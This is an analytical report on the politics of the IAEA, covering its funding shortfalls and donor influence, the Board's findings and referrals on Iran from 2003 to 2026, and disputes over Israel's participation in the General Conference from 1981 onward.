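Governments set a target each year for the main voluntary fund, the Technical Cooperation Fund. The draft target for 2027 was €98 million. Countries aren't obliged to pay, so the Group of 77 keeps asking for resources that are "sufficient, assured and predictable". It also wants the target to change by the same percentage as the regular operating budget.

This link is the basis of the bargain between the two sides. Western countries that want more money for safeguards need the votes of developing countries, which ask for more technical cooperation in return, as they did in 2003. What developing countries get is less secure, because every member has to pay for an increase in the safeguards budget, while a higher target for technical cooperation is only a sum that governments hope to raise. If donors pay less than the target, developing countries cannot take back their votes.

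### What donors pay for

Voluntary contributions made up 34.7% of the agency's revenue in 2025, or about €246 million, according to the Group of 77. They fell by 5.1% from the year before. Tilemann and Carlson write that some governments have refused a larger regular budget, then offered extrabudgetary money for programmes they consider vital. The United States has long been a major donor of such money, and China has become a significant one.

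Donors can generally specify what their contributions are for, and some attach conditions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, for example, offered money for the fuel bank only if governments provided twice as much. A finance ministry can also stop a voluntary contribution more easily than a legally required one, which makes voluntary funding attractive to governments but unreliable for the agency. Donors also pay part of the cost of administering their projects, but the EU (2026) noted a gap between this income and the spending charged to it.

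Nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, depends most heavily on donors. The regular budget for 2026 provides €7.3 million for it, and the agency wanted another €43 million from donors. If donors give that much, they will cover 85% of the cost. The EU, whose members are among the agency's large contributors, calls this excessive.

Funding for safeguards is more secure. Of the €195.8 million the agency planned to spend on applying them in 2026, the regular budget covers €151.1 million, or 77%. The agency hoped donors would pay the remaining €44.7 million, including €11.1 million for capital investment. Even so, an important inspection task can depend on extra money. After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, Yukiya Amano said the agency needed another $10.6 million a year to monitor the deal. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained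 that some members of Congress wanted to block funds. Doing so could have made it harder to check Iran's compliance, even though those members could not change the terms Iran had accepted.

### Late payments in 2025–26

Assessed contributions are compulsory, but the IAEA cannot force a government to pay on time. It ran short of cash in 2023 and recovered the following year as members paid. Cash was short again by November 2025, when Grossi told the Board of a "serious liquidity situation". The EU (2025) replied that all its members had paid in full. By May 2026, the EU put unpaid contributions to the regular budget at €124.2 million, or 28% of the 2025 assessment, and called the increase unprecedented.

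In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August. The EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) said that more than half the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year. It did not name them, but Tilemann and Carlson named the United States and China, writing in September that both had increasingly failed to pay on time, while Japan, South Korea and Australia had paid in full. Many small countries also pay late, but their shares are too small to cause a crisis of this size.

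The American delays were part of a wider policy. In January 2026 the United States owed the UN's regular budget nearly $2.2 billion, and The Spokesman-Review reported that the Trump administration had refused to pay anything. The United States had also put financial pressure on the IAEA in 1982 by suspending payments in a dispute over Israel. China's delays at the IAEA are harder to explain, since it had paid its UN dues in full up to the start of 2026.

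The agency still spent 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, so the late payments did not prevent it from carrying out most of that year's programme. The uncertainty did the damage, because managers who do not know when money will arrive have to reschedule or cancel work, even if the government eventually pays. Grossi warned in June that without significant payments soon, the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations, which include safeguards inspections.

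The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a smaller inspection agency in The Hague, has had the same problem, but worse. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its $91 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. It had used up an €8 million reserve and planned to pause operations in December. Its work on destroying chemical weapons in Syria was also at risk.

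The IAEA's reserve is the Working Capital Fund. The Secretariat has proposed increasing it to one-twelfth of the regular budget, about €37 million, and the EU supports this. That would pay for one month's work, while unpaid contributions in the spring of 2026 equaled more than three months of the budget. A larger fund would help with ordinary delays, but it could not replace the contribution of a country that owes a fifth or a quarter of the budget.

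The only formal penalty for not paying is that a member loses its vote once it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years. Tilemann and Carlson think this has been enough to prevent long defaults. But at their present shares, the United States and China could together owe almost 90% of all members' assessments for a year before either lost its vote.

### Do the donors steer the agency?

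The Group of 77 warns that relying too much on extrabudgetary money could damage the agency's effectiveness and independence. Tilemann and Carlson fear that donors will gain disproportionate influence over its priorities. Neither cites a case in which a donor changed a safeguards finding, and inspectors' basic work depends mainly on assessed contributions. Donors much more clearly influence what the agency works on. Almost everyone in Vienna supports nuclear security in principle, but the regular budget for nuclear security would pay for only a small part of the present programme, so donors largely decide which projects go ahead.

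Defenders of voluntary funding usually reply that the work would not happen without it. This is true as long as the regular budget stays frozen, and developing countries benefit too. In 2026 the agency wanted €15.2 million from donors for food and agriculture, more than the €13.5 million allotted to that work in the regular budget. The Group of 77 supports Grossi's search for new donors, provided that it does not take money away from technical cooperation. But some of the governments that offer voluntary money helped to create the shortage by insisting on zero growth in the regular budget, so they can hardly defend the influence they gain from donating by treating the shortage as outside their control.

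Moving every activity into the regular budget would not remove that influence, because governments can withhold compulsory payments too. Tilemann and Carlson describe the present delays as "bullying behaviour" that could unduly influence the agency's programmes. Grossi was more forgiving when speaking in Washington in August 2026 as a candidate to lead the UN. According to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*, he called assessed contributions an obligation but said he did not find the American decision to withhold or delay money from the UN "illogical". At the time, his own agency was waiting for American money, and he needed to avoid an American veto of his candidacy.

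## Iran and the Board's findings of non-compliance

The Board decides what inspectors' findings mean. Between 2003 and 2026 it adopted 22 resolutions on Iran, and it found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and again in June 2025. The Statute requires the Board to report such breaches to the UN Security Council, but both times it postponed the report. It made the first in February 2006 and the second in September 2026.

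### How a report becomes a finding

On paper, Article XII.C makes the path from an inspector's report to the Security Council almost automatic. But Pierre Goldschmidt, who used to run the agency's safeguards department, accepts in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that the Board need not make a formal finding if it thinks the circumstances do not warrant one. The Board must report only non-compliance that it has found, so governments that want to avoid a referral to the Security Council can avoid the finding.

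Member states have never agreed on what "non-compliance" means. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, reads it as a material breach serious enough to concern the Security Council. The standard safeguards agreement does not contain the word, but its paragraph 19 allows the Board to report a state if the agency cannot confirm that the state has diverted no nuclear material to weapons. Carlson explains that the negotiators wanted the Board to be able to act without proof, because inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb. But paragraph 19 uses "may" where the Statute uses "shall", and the agreement gives the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. Governments can therefore cite legal texts both for acting and for waiting.

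Peter Jenkins, a former ambassador to the agency, says in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible* that governors have in practice asked whether the Security Council needs to know about a case. In the cases that the Board referred, inspectors had found undeclared nuclear work connected with making material for bombs. They also had evidence of deliberate concealment and at least grounds to suspect that the government wanted the ability to build weapons, though the Board did not insist on proof.

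The Director General's choice of words can influence whether the Board finds non-compliance. Until 2003, Directors General used the term "non-compliance" when they reported a breach, and the Board followed them. That year the United States pressed Mohamed ElBaradei to use it about Iran, hoping to trigger a referral. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Tehran and preferred that he avoid it. *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) reports that the agency's lawyers told ElBaradei he could decide whether and when to report non-compliance and what to call it. They also concluded that "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing. ElBaradei wrote of "breaches", and the Board made no finding of non-compliance.

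Goldschmidt compares four cases from the next fifteen months:

| Country | The Director General's report | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, November 2003 | "Breaches of its obligation to comply" | Adopted a resolution without a finding |
| Libya, February–March 2004 | "In breach of its obligation to comply" | Found non-compliance and told the Security Council "for information purposes only" |
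| South Korea, November 2004 | Failure to report enrichment and plutonium experiments, "a matter of serious concern" | Adopted no resolution; the Chair summed up the discussion |
| Egypt, February 2005 | Repeated failures to report material and facilities, "a matter of concern" | Adopted no resolution; the Chair summed up the discussion |

Libya had admitted to a secret weapons programme but was giving it up, so the Board praised the country while reporting it. South Korea had itself told the agency about its laboratory-scale experiments, and its government said it had not known about them. Jenkins thinks the Board was right to see no threat to peace there, although he concedes that a formal finding would have been useful. Goldschmidt calls the South Korean and Egyptian cases "unfortunate precedents" and thinks politics played a part. Jenkins's distinction is reasonable, but South Korea is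 an American ally, so Iran could easily argue that the Board was judging governments by their alliances.

Jenkins thinks defining non-compliance would be dangerous, because a majority could excuse a serious violation that fell outside the definition. He prefers to treat past cases as something like case law, but the Board does not explain its reasons, so governments can disagree about what a precedent means. Even the number of cases is uncertain. Carlson counts six up to 2022, while Findlay had already counted eight by 2016 because he included South Korea and Egypt.

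### The resolutions, 2003–2026

The IAEA publishes a list of its resolutions on Iran but rarely publishes the votes. Most of the vote counts below come from diplomats who described the closed meetings to reporters.

| Date | Main decision or demand | For–against–abstaining | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2003 | Give a full account of past nuclear work by the end of October | Consensus | – |
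| 26 November 2003 | Correct past breaches; no finding | Consensus | – |
| 13 March 2004 | Explain omissions from the October 2003 account | Consensus | – |
| 18 June 2004 | Cooperate faster and answer questions about centrifuges | Consensus | – |
| 18 September 2004 | Suspend all work related to enrichment | Consensus | – |
| 29 November 2004 | Keep up the suspension | Consensus | – |
| 11 August 2005 | Restore the suspension | Consensus | – |
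| 24 September 2005 | Finding of non-compliance, referral postponed | 22–1–12 | Venezuela |
| 4 February 2006 | Referral to the Security Council | 27–3–5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela |
| 27 November 2009 | Stop building the enrichment plant at Fordow | 25–3–6 | Cuba, Malaysia, Venezuela |
| 18 November 2011 | Answer questions about possible weapons work | 32–2–1 | Cuba, Ecuador |
| 13 September 2012 | Give the access needed to settle those questions | 31–1–3 | Cuba |
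| 15 December 2015 | Inquiry into past weapons work closed | Consensus | – |
| 19 June 2020 | Let inspectors into two suspected sites | 25–2–7 | China, Russia |
| 8 June 2022 | Explain uranium traces at undeclared sites | 30–2–3 | China, Russia |
| 17 November 2022 | Explain the traces without delay | 26–2–5 | China, Russia |
| 5 June 2024 | Explain the traces at two remaining sites | 20–2–12 | China, Russia |
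| 21 November 2024 | The same, with a full report from the Director General | 19–3–12 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia |
| 12 June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance, referral postponed | 19–3–11 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia |
| 20 November 2025 | Account for enriched uranium and admit inspectors | 19–3–12 | China, Niger, Russia |
| 10 June 2026 | The same, with a threat of referral | 21–3–10 | China, Niger, Russia |
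| 9 September 2026 | Referral to the Security Council | 23–3–8 | China, Niger, Russia |

Russia and China voted for the referral in 2006 and for the next three resolutions, but they have opposed every resolution since 2020. In 2018, the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal that all three countries had negotiated with Iran, and Russia and China have blamed the United States for much of what followed.

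### Delay and referral, 2003–06

The first case began in 2002, when allegations emerged that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. On 21 October 2003 the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany visited Tehran. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, cooperate fully with the agency and sign an Additional Protocol. The ministers replied that if Iran did this, the Board should be able to settle the immediate problem. Goldschmidt explains that this meant the ministers would not seek a referral in November.

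ElBaradei's report the following month was damning, but the Board kept to the bargain and adopted its resolution by consensus. The American ambassador said the Board had recognised Iran's past conduct as non-compliance. PBS (2003) reported that Iran's foreign ministry said the same text had proved that Iran's activities were peaceful and honest. The wording allowed negotiations to continue by leaving open whether Iran was in breach.

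The European bargain collapsed in August 2005, when Iran restarted a plant that turns uranium into the gas used for enrichment. In September the American ambassador, Gregory Schulte, told the governors that the Statute required them to report Iran. Two days later the EU proposed referring Iran before the end of the year unless it halted some of its work, according to Scoop's *U.S. Believes Its Time To Report Iran to SC*. ElBaradei openly opposed a finding. Jenkins cites this as a reason not to let the Director General make findings alone, even though he might seem more neutral than a board of governments.

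On 24 September the Board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches" were non-compliance, but said it would decide the "timing and content" of the report to the Security Council later. The Statute sets no deadline for the report, and Jenkins says the Board used this to put pressure on Iran. In every earlier case, the report had followed the finding within days.

The pressure did not change Iran's course, and the Board referred the case a little over four months later. But the delay may have helped the sponsors build a larger majority. The two votes are not fully comparable because several elected members had changed, but Russia and China were on the Board both times and moved from abstaining to voting yes.

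In 2009 an international commission on nuclear disarmament complained that a delay of nearly three years had put the IAEA's credibility at risk. It wanted the Board to make technical judgments and leave politics to the Security Council. Jenkins replied that the delay after November 2003 had been less than two years, and that nearly all the governors had been content with it. Iran suspended much of its enrichment work during that time, which an early referral might not have achieved.

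The referral had mixed results. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol, so inspectors lost some of their access. The Security Council ordered Iran to halt enrichment and imposed sanctions when it refused. Findlay calls the agency's later reports on the enrichment ban "pointless", because Iran had said from the start that it would never accept the ban. Iran also claimed that the referral was illegal because no inspector had used the word "non-compliance". Goldschmidt rejects this argument, pointing out that ElBaradei also avoided the word in Libya's case, where nobody doubted the breach.

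### The Director General's deals and the closure of 2015

Directors General have sometimes tried to settle these disputes directly with Tehran. In August 2007 ElBaradei's staff agreed a "work plan" with Iran, under which it would answer the agency's questions one subject at a time. Western governments complained that he was exceeding his authority and helping Iran stall. By early 2008 Iran had answered most of the questions, which settled many smaller issues. But it dismissed the documents about suspected weapons research as forgeries, so the most serious issue remained open.

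Yukiya Amano made the next important deal on 14 July 2015, the day six powers and the EU concluded their nuclear agreement with Iran. He and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation signed a "road-map" for ending the weapons inquiry within months. In his final assessment, on 2 December, he reported no sign of weapons-related work after 2009, but he also recorded that the agency had been unable to check everything, notably at the Parchin military base, and that some of Iran's explanations were implausible.

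Findlay found the assessment extraordinary for two reasons. Amano measured progress against a list of agreed steps instead of Iran's safeguards agreement, and the agency itself had to take some of those steps. He also did not promise to keep pursuing the unanswered questions. On 15 December the Board noted that both sides had completed the steps on time, and it closed its consideration of the subject without declaring that every issue had been resolved.

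The governments gave up a full account of Iran's old weapons research in exchange for other concessions. Under the wider agreement, Iran had to remove most of its working centrifuges, send most of its enriched uranium abroad and accept stricter inspections. Those concessions might have been worth more than a full account, and insisting on one could have lost the governments the agreement.

The drawback of closing the inquiry became clearer later. The agency has since concluded that Iran kept nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, then moved it to an unknown location. It was therefore still at Turquzabad when the Board closed the inquiry. But Iran still had to declare all its nuclear material after the inquiry closed, and the uranium traces that inspectors found at undeclared sites became the basis of the second case.

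Rafael Grossi also combined pressure from the Board with his own talks with Iran. In June 2020 the Board called on Iran to admit inspectors to two sites. Grossi travelled to Tehran in August, and Iran let them in. In March 2023 he and Iran issued a joint statement promising further cooperation, but in 2025 he was still trying to get Iran to carry it out.

### June 2025: the finding and the attack

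On 31 May 2025 Grossi sent governments a report on the traces. He concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, which had been part of a secret, organised programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Some uranium from laboratory experiments in the 1990s was also missing from the accounts. The agency could not tell whether Iran had used up the undeclared material, mixed it with declared stocks or kept it hidden.

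The Board turned this into three findings on 12 June, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025):

- Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over the undeclared material and activities was non-compliance under Article XII.C.
- The agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, which is the test in paragraph 19.
- Grossi's inability to give assurance that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council.

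The first finding was more about Iran's recent refusal to explain itself than about the old programme. The second did not depend on how governments defined non-compliance. The sponsors had therefore based the case on several legal grounds, but they again postponed the referral, in almost the same words as in 2005. The Board also endorsed the talks then under way between Washington and Tehran.

The resolution passed with 19 governments in favor, according to MyJoyOnline. Iran announced that it would open another enrichment site and install better centrifuges at Fordow, DW reported. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined. Inspectors had been due to visit the new plant at Isfahan the day the bombing began (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). They had still not seen it in November 2026.

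Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the attacks. It later let inspectors return to undamaged sites, such as the power reactor at Bushehr, but not to the bombed ones. The agency thus lost track of a stockpile it had estimated at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. By the agency's measure, that stockpile would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further.

On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. On 28 September the old UN resolutions on Iran came back into force through the "snapback" procedure of the 2015 deal, although Iran, Russia and China deny that this was legal. Iran responded by declaring the Cairo agreement void. Davenport reports that by 12 November Iran had taken no steps to carry it out.

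On 20 November the Board adopted another resolution called *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It asked Grossi to report every quarter on the amount, form and location of Iran's enriched uranium, and to send the reports to the Security Council as well. Iran then formally ended the Cairo agreement and blamed the resolution.

### Fifteen months to a referral

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the agency still had no access to the bombed sites when the Board met in June. Western officials had discussed a referral but left it out of their draft resolution, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. Israel publicly called for a referral. The Board instead regretted that Iran had not corrected its non-compliance over the previous twelve months and said it was ready to settle the timing of a referral.

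The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations* (2026), the text the Board adopted in June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates the finding to June 2026.

The Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September. The United States, Britain, France and Germany argued that it was only doing what it had been obliged to do since it found Iran in non-compliance. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they said the Board had put off the referral at its meetings in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. They said that patience had brought no improvement, and that the Board was required to report a breach just as Iran was required to comply with safeguards.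 The Board's resolution instructed Grossi to send the earlier findings to the UN in New York and to continue his quarterly reports, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

Iran's foreign ministry replied that there was nothing to refer, because the supposed violations resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. That fairly describes part of the dispute over access, but not the June 2025 finding, which concerned Iran's conduct since 2019 and preceded the attacks. Russia and China joined Iran in calling the referral legally baseless and political. Because both can veto new sanctions in the Security Council, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*.

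Inspections at the bombed sites had still not resumed by the Board's meeting in November. The agency's only inspection in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, from 12 to 15 September. JNS described it as the only visit since June 2025, but Davenport had reported earlier access to undamaged sites. Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" towards normal inspections. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, reported on 19 November that the four Western powers had accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran had told the agency that inspections could not resume until the United States lifted its military threat.

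### Who abstains

News reports of the latest votes name the opponents but not the abstainers. The list of sponsors in September 2026 makes it possible to narrow them down. Thirteen governments co-sponsored the text with the four Western powers: Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Chile, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Peru, Portugal and Romania. All seventeen were on the Board. If they all voted yes, another six votes came from a group of fifteen that also contained all eight abstainers and a member that could not vote because of arrears:

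- Brazil, Colombia and Venezuela
- Egypt, Ghana, Morocco, South Africa and Togo
- India, Jordan, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
- Georgia, the Philippines and Thailand

Most of these countries belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, but they did not vote as a bloc. Findlay gives several reasons why governments abstain in such cases. Some doubt the evidence, which has become more technical and harder to judge. Others want to give the accused state more time, or would rather keep the matter in Vienna than hand it to an unpredictable Security Council. An abstention also spares a government from choosing publicly between Iran and the West.

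Votes in favour of the Board's resolutions on Iran fell from 30 in June 2022 to 20 in June 2024. All 22 elected seats had come up for election in those two years, so some of the fall probably reflects a change in the Board's membership. Some governments that believed the inspectors may also have doubted that another resolution would help. The Board kept making the same demand about the uranium traces, and Iran had often responded to criticism by expanding its nuclear work or restricting inspectors.

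The partial recovery in 2026 is easier to interpret. The Board had the same members for the votes in November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026, and 34 of them voted each time. Support rose from 19 to 21 and then to 23, while abstentions fell by the same number and the three opponents stayed the same. At least four governments must therefore have changed their votes. Inspectors had gone more than a year without access to the bombed sites, which strengthened the case against Iran, and the sponsors could present the September text as a legal formality. The war may also have had an effect, as Iran was striking American targets in Jordan, a Board member, in the week of the September vote.

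### Enforcement, escalation or cover for force?

The Western governments' main argument is that if Iran could ignore its safeguards agreement for years without a finding, the next government with something to hide would expect the same treatment. The Board's resolutions have also sometimes worked. Iran accepted the European terms in October 2003 while it faced a possible referral, and it opened the two sites in 2020 after the Board had demanded access. In both cases Iran could satisfy the demand with a limited concession and was in negotiations at the time.

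Critics say that resolutions make Iran less cooperative. After the 2006 referral, inspectors had less access. Iran responded to the 2025 finding with plans for more enrichment, and to that November's resolution by ending the Cairo agreement. The last example supports the critics less than it seems to, because Iran had done nothing to carry out that agreement. Iran had also announced some of its measures as retaliation, and if the Board gave way to such threats, any state under investigation could set the terms of the investigation. Still, inspectors depend on Iran to let them in, so the Board has to consider how Iran is likely to react, even if the reaction is illegitimate.

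Iran's most serious charge is that the Board gave its enemies cover for war. Before the June 2026 vote, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi reminded other governments that Israel's 2025 attack came within 24 hours of the non-compliance finding, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* adds that the 2026 war began a day after the agency reported renewed activity near bombed sites. The finding can hardly have caused Israel's attack, since a campaign that large takes far more than a day to prepare, but it may have made the attack easier to defend in public. The Board did not authorise force, however, and it expressly supported negotiations. It cannot suppress accurate findings just because a government might misuse them.

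The threat of further attacks also complicates access. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the Western powers cite the agency's view that no technical or nuclear safety problem prevents inspections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador called compliance impossible while the war continued. Five days before the September vote, President Trump had said that the United States might soon hit a fortified site near Natanz. Iran is legally obliged to tell the agency where its uranium is, but it has an obvious reason to withhold this if it expects more air strikes.

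The sponsors have done little to answer that fear. The resolutions of November 2025 and June 2026 do not mention the attacks, and Iran complained that the referral did not mention them either. The United States, a Board member, and Israel, which is not on the Board, were among the governments demanding that inspectors return to sites the two countries had bombed.

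## Israel before the Board and the General Conference

In June 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that the IAEA was inspecting. The Board condemned the attack within five days, but most of the agency's later disputes over Israel have taken place in the General Conference.

One reason is that Israel can legally keep inspectors out of its reactor at Dimona, because it is outside the NPT and accepts only limited safeguards. Its refusal is therefore not a breach that the Board can judge. Critics of Israel do not need a breach to act in the Conference, where they can normally pass a recommendation by simple majority.

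The other reason is that the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and the EU countries have a smaller share of the votes in the Conference than on the Board. They held 40% of the seats on the Board of 2025–26, but they have only 32 of the 182 votes in the Conference, or about 18%. Every Arab member can vote in the Conference, whereas only four had seats on that Board. Israel has a vote only in the Conference, because none of the IAEA's regional areas has accepted it as a member.

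### Osirak and the first attempt at suspension

Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak research reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the reactor was under safeguards. On 12 June the Board "strongly condemned" Israel and recommended that the Conference stop the agency's technical assistance to Israel and consider suspending its membership rights. A week later the UN Security Council, with the United States voting in favour, also condemned the attack in Resolution 487, which called on Israel to place its nuclear facilities under safeguards.

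Iraq wanted the Conference to expel Israel. The State Department's *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981), a declassified assessment, describes the bargaining that September. Many members of the Group of 77 thought that expelling Israel would make it harder to bring inspectors into its plants, so they changed Iraq's draft from expulsion to suspension. Suspension takes a two-thirds majority, and the United States set out to assemble a "blocking third". Western Europe and its allies did not have enough votes without most of the Latin Americans, several of whom were about to abstain. Washington warned governments that if the Conference suspended Israel, the United States would walk out and reconsider its part in the agency. Enough governments changed their minds that Iraq accepted a year's delay.

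The European Community had offered a milder text that would have halted assistance to Israel "for the time being", called for exploring ways to give Iraq more, and warned that another attack would have serious consequences for Israel's position in the agency. Iraq refused it. The Conference adopted the Group of 77's amended draft by 51 votes to 8, with 27 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1982). The resolution described the bombing as an attack on the agency itself and cut off Israel's assistance immediately. It also put Israel's suspension on the agenda for 1982, in case Israel had not complied with Resolution 487 by then.

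The resolution's supporters did not agree on what Israel had done wrong. The resolution included a complaint that Israel was outside the NPT. India and Argentina, which were also outside the treaty, voted for the resolution but objected to that complaint. India's delegate said the attack would have been just as reprehensible if Iraq had accepted no safeguards at all. Israel replied that it had an "immaculate record" on inspections and dues, and that the Statute did not oblige any member to accept safeguards on everything it owned. Britain, speaking for the European Community, condemned the attack but agreed with Israel on this point. The threat of suspension therefore had a weak legal basis, since Article XIX reserves that penalty for members that persistently violate the Statute or their agreements under it.

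### The credentials vote of 1982

The Conference returned to the question on 24 September 1982, a few days after the massacre of Palestinians in refugee camps in Beirut, which Israeli forces then controlled. The draft resolution on suspension now cited Israel's occupation of Lebanon as well as the attack on the reactor. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1983), the vote was 43 to 27 in favour, with 16 abstentions, which left the resolution four votes short of a two-thirds majority.

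Iraq tried another approach the same afternoon. At each session the Conference approves the delegates' credentials, the documents in which governments name their representatives. Approval needs only a simple majority. Iraq proposed approving everyone's credentials except Israel's, arguing that Israel could not represent the people of territories it had annexed. American officials had expected this move a year earlier.

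| Votes on 24 September 1982 | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend Israel's rights of membership | 43 | 27 | 16 | Failed; needed 47 |
| Reject Israel's credentials, as first announced | 40 | 40 | 6 | Failed on a tie |
| The same vote with Madagascar added | 41 | 40 | 6 | Passed |
| US appeal against adding Madagascar | 37 | 40 | 9 | Failed |
| The whole credentials resolution, as amended | 41 | 39 | 5 | Passed |

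The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983) shows how a late vote carried a motion that had failed on a tie. The Conference's President, Siazon of the Philippines, had already announced the tie when Madagascar's delegate said that he had been present and wanted to vote yes. The agency's legal director advised counting the vote, saying that the Board had accepted a late vote the year before and that a defect of form should not deprive a country of its right to vote. The American delegate answered that this case was different because the result had already been announced, and that reopening a ballot required a two-thirds majority. Siazon acknowledged that the UN General Assembly accepted late votes only until the announcement, but he counted this one anyway. When the Dutch delegate asked how late a vote could be, Siazon called the question "purely academic".

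The roll calls show how much the lower threshold mattered. Ten governments that had abstained on suspension in the morning, including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya and Mexico, voted against Iraq in the afternoon. Opposition rose from 27 to 40 and support fell slightly, but Iraq still won. Mexico then switched from no to yes in the final vote, which would otherwise have been another tie.

Denmark's delegate objected that the Conference had in effect suspended a member by simple majority, although the Statute requires two-thirds. This objection is more serious than the one about Madagascar, because it would apply even if Iraq had won by ten votes. Morocco's delegate defended the result as ordinary democratic procedure, which is hard to accept when the same members had rejected suspension a few hours earlier.

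The British, American and Italian delegations walked out. The decision had very little practical effect on Israel. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency*, Israel had already taken part in all but about the last hour of the session, and the decision lapsed when the session closed.

### How Washington came back

The United States stopped its payments and spent three months reviewing its membership. Hans Blix, the Director General, told the United Nations General Assembly that the IAEA was in the news for this quarrel rather than its work. American officials wanted other governments to worry. The State Department's *IG on IAEA Reassessment* (1982), the notes of a November meeting, records in a somewhat satisfied tone that the officials had convinced the British that the United States would not fully return in time for that month's technical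 assistance committee.

By January the review had reached three conclusions, according to a draft report to President Reagan attached to the State Department's *Interagency Group Meeting on IAEA Reassessment* (1983). Safeguards were critical to American security, no other system could replace them soon, and Blix, his senior staff and key member states would help keep unrelated politics out of the agency and protect Israel's right to take part. The first two were already true in September, so the walkout can have gained only the third, which was a promise of help rather than a change in the rules.

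Congress had meanwhile made it harder for the United States to return. An amendment by Senator Kasten released $10 million for the agency only if the Board certified that Israel could participate fully. The United States owed $14.5 million by then. Israel was still a member, so the certification would be true, but one ambassador from a developing country told The Christian Science Monitor not to expect the Board to vote for it. American officials hoped that a letter from Blix on the Board's behalf would be enough. The agency had money until November 1983 and expected to have to slow its safeguards work if the dispute continued. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (5)* (1983) reported that Reagan lifted the boycott in late February.

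The United States kept threatening to withdraw after the boycott ended. When Israel's opponents challenged its credentials again at the 1983 Conference, the American delegate said his country would withdraw from the session and suspend its participation if they succeeded, according to the IAEA record. Washington was still giving the same warning two years later (Los Angeles Times' *The World*, 1985).

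American budget law also made funding for the IAEA conditional on Israel's right to participate. In March 1994 Secretary of State Warren Christopher certified in *Determination Under Title I of the Foreign Operations, Export Financing, and Related* that Israel was not being denied this right. The House bill for the 2026 fiscal year still includes the condition, which *FINAL – FY26 House NSRP*, a guide by the Foundation for Middle East Peace, calls "perennial".

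### The votes on "Israeli nuclear capabilities"

Arab governments also took the less drastic step of asking the Conference for a resolution on Israel's nuclear programme that would not affect its membership. Jewish Virtual Library's *IAEA General Conference Resolution on Israel's Nuclear Capability* (1987) reproduces an early one, titled "Israeli nuclear capabilities and threat". Later versions called on Israel to join the NPT as a country without nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all its nuclear sites. They in effect asked Israel to disarm, but they were non-binding recommendations.

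| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Result | Sponsors and lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 48 | 29 | 12 | Adopted | Arab states, without Egypt |
| 2009 | 49 | 46 | Not reported | Adopted | Arab states, with support from the Non-Aligned Movement |
| 2010 | 46 | 51 | 23 | Defeated | Arab Group; Washington lobbied against |
| 2011–12 | – | – | – | No vote | Arab states did not propose the text |
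| 2013 | 43 | 51 | Not reported | Defeated | 18 Arab states |
| 2014 | 45 | 58 | 27 | Defeated | 17 or 18 Arab states |
| 2015 | 43 | 61 | 33 | Defeated | Led by Egypt; Israel's prime minister lobbied against |

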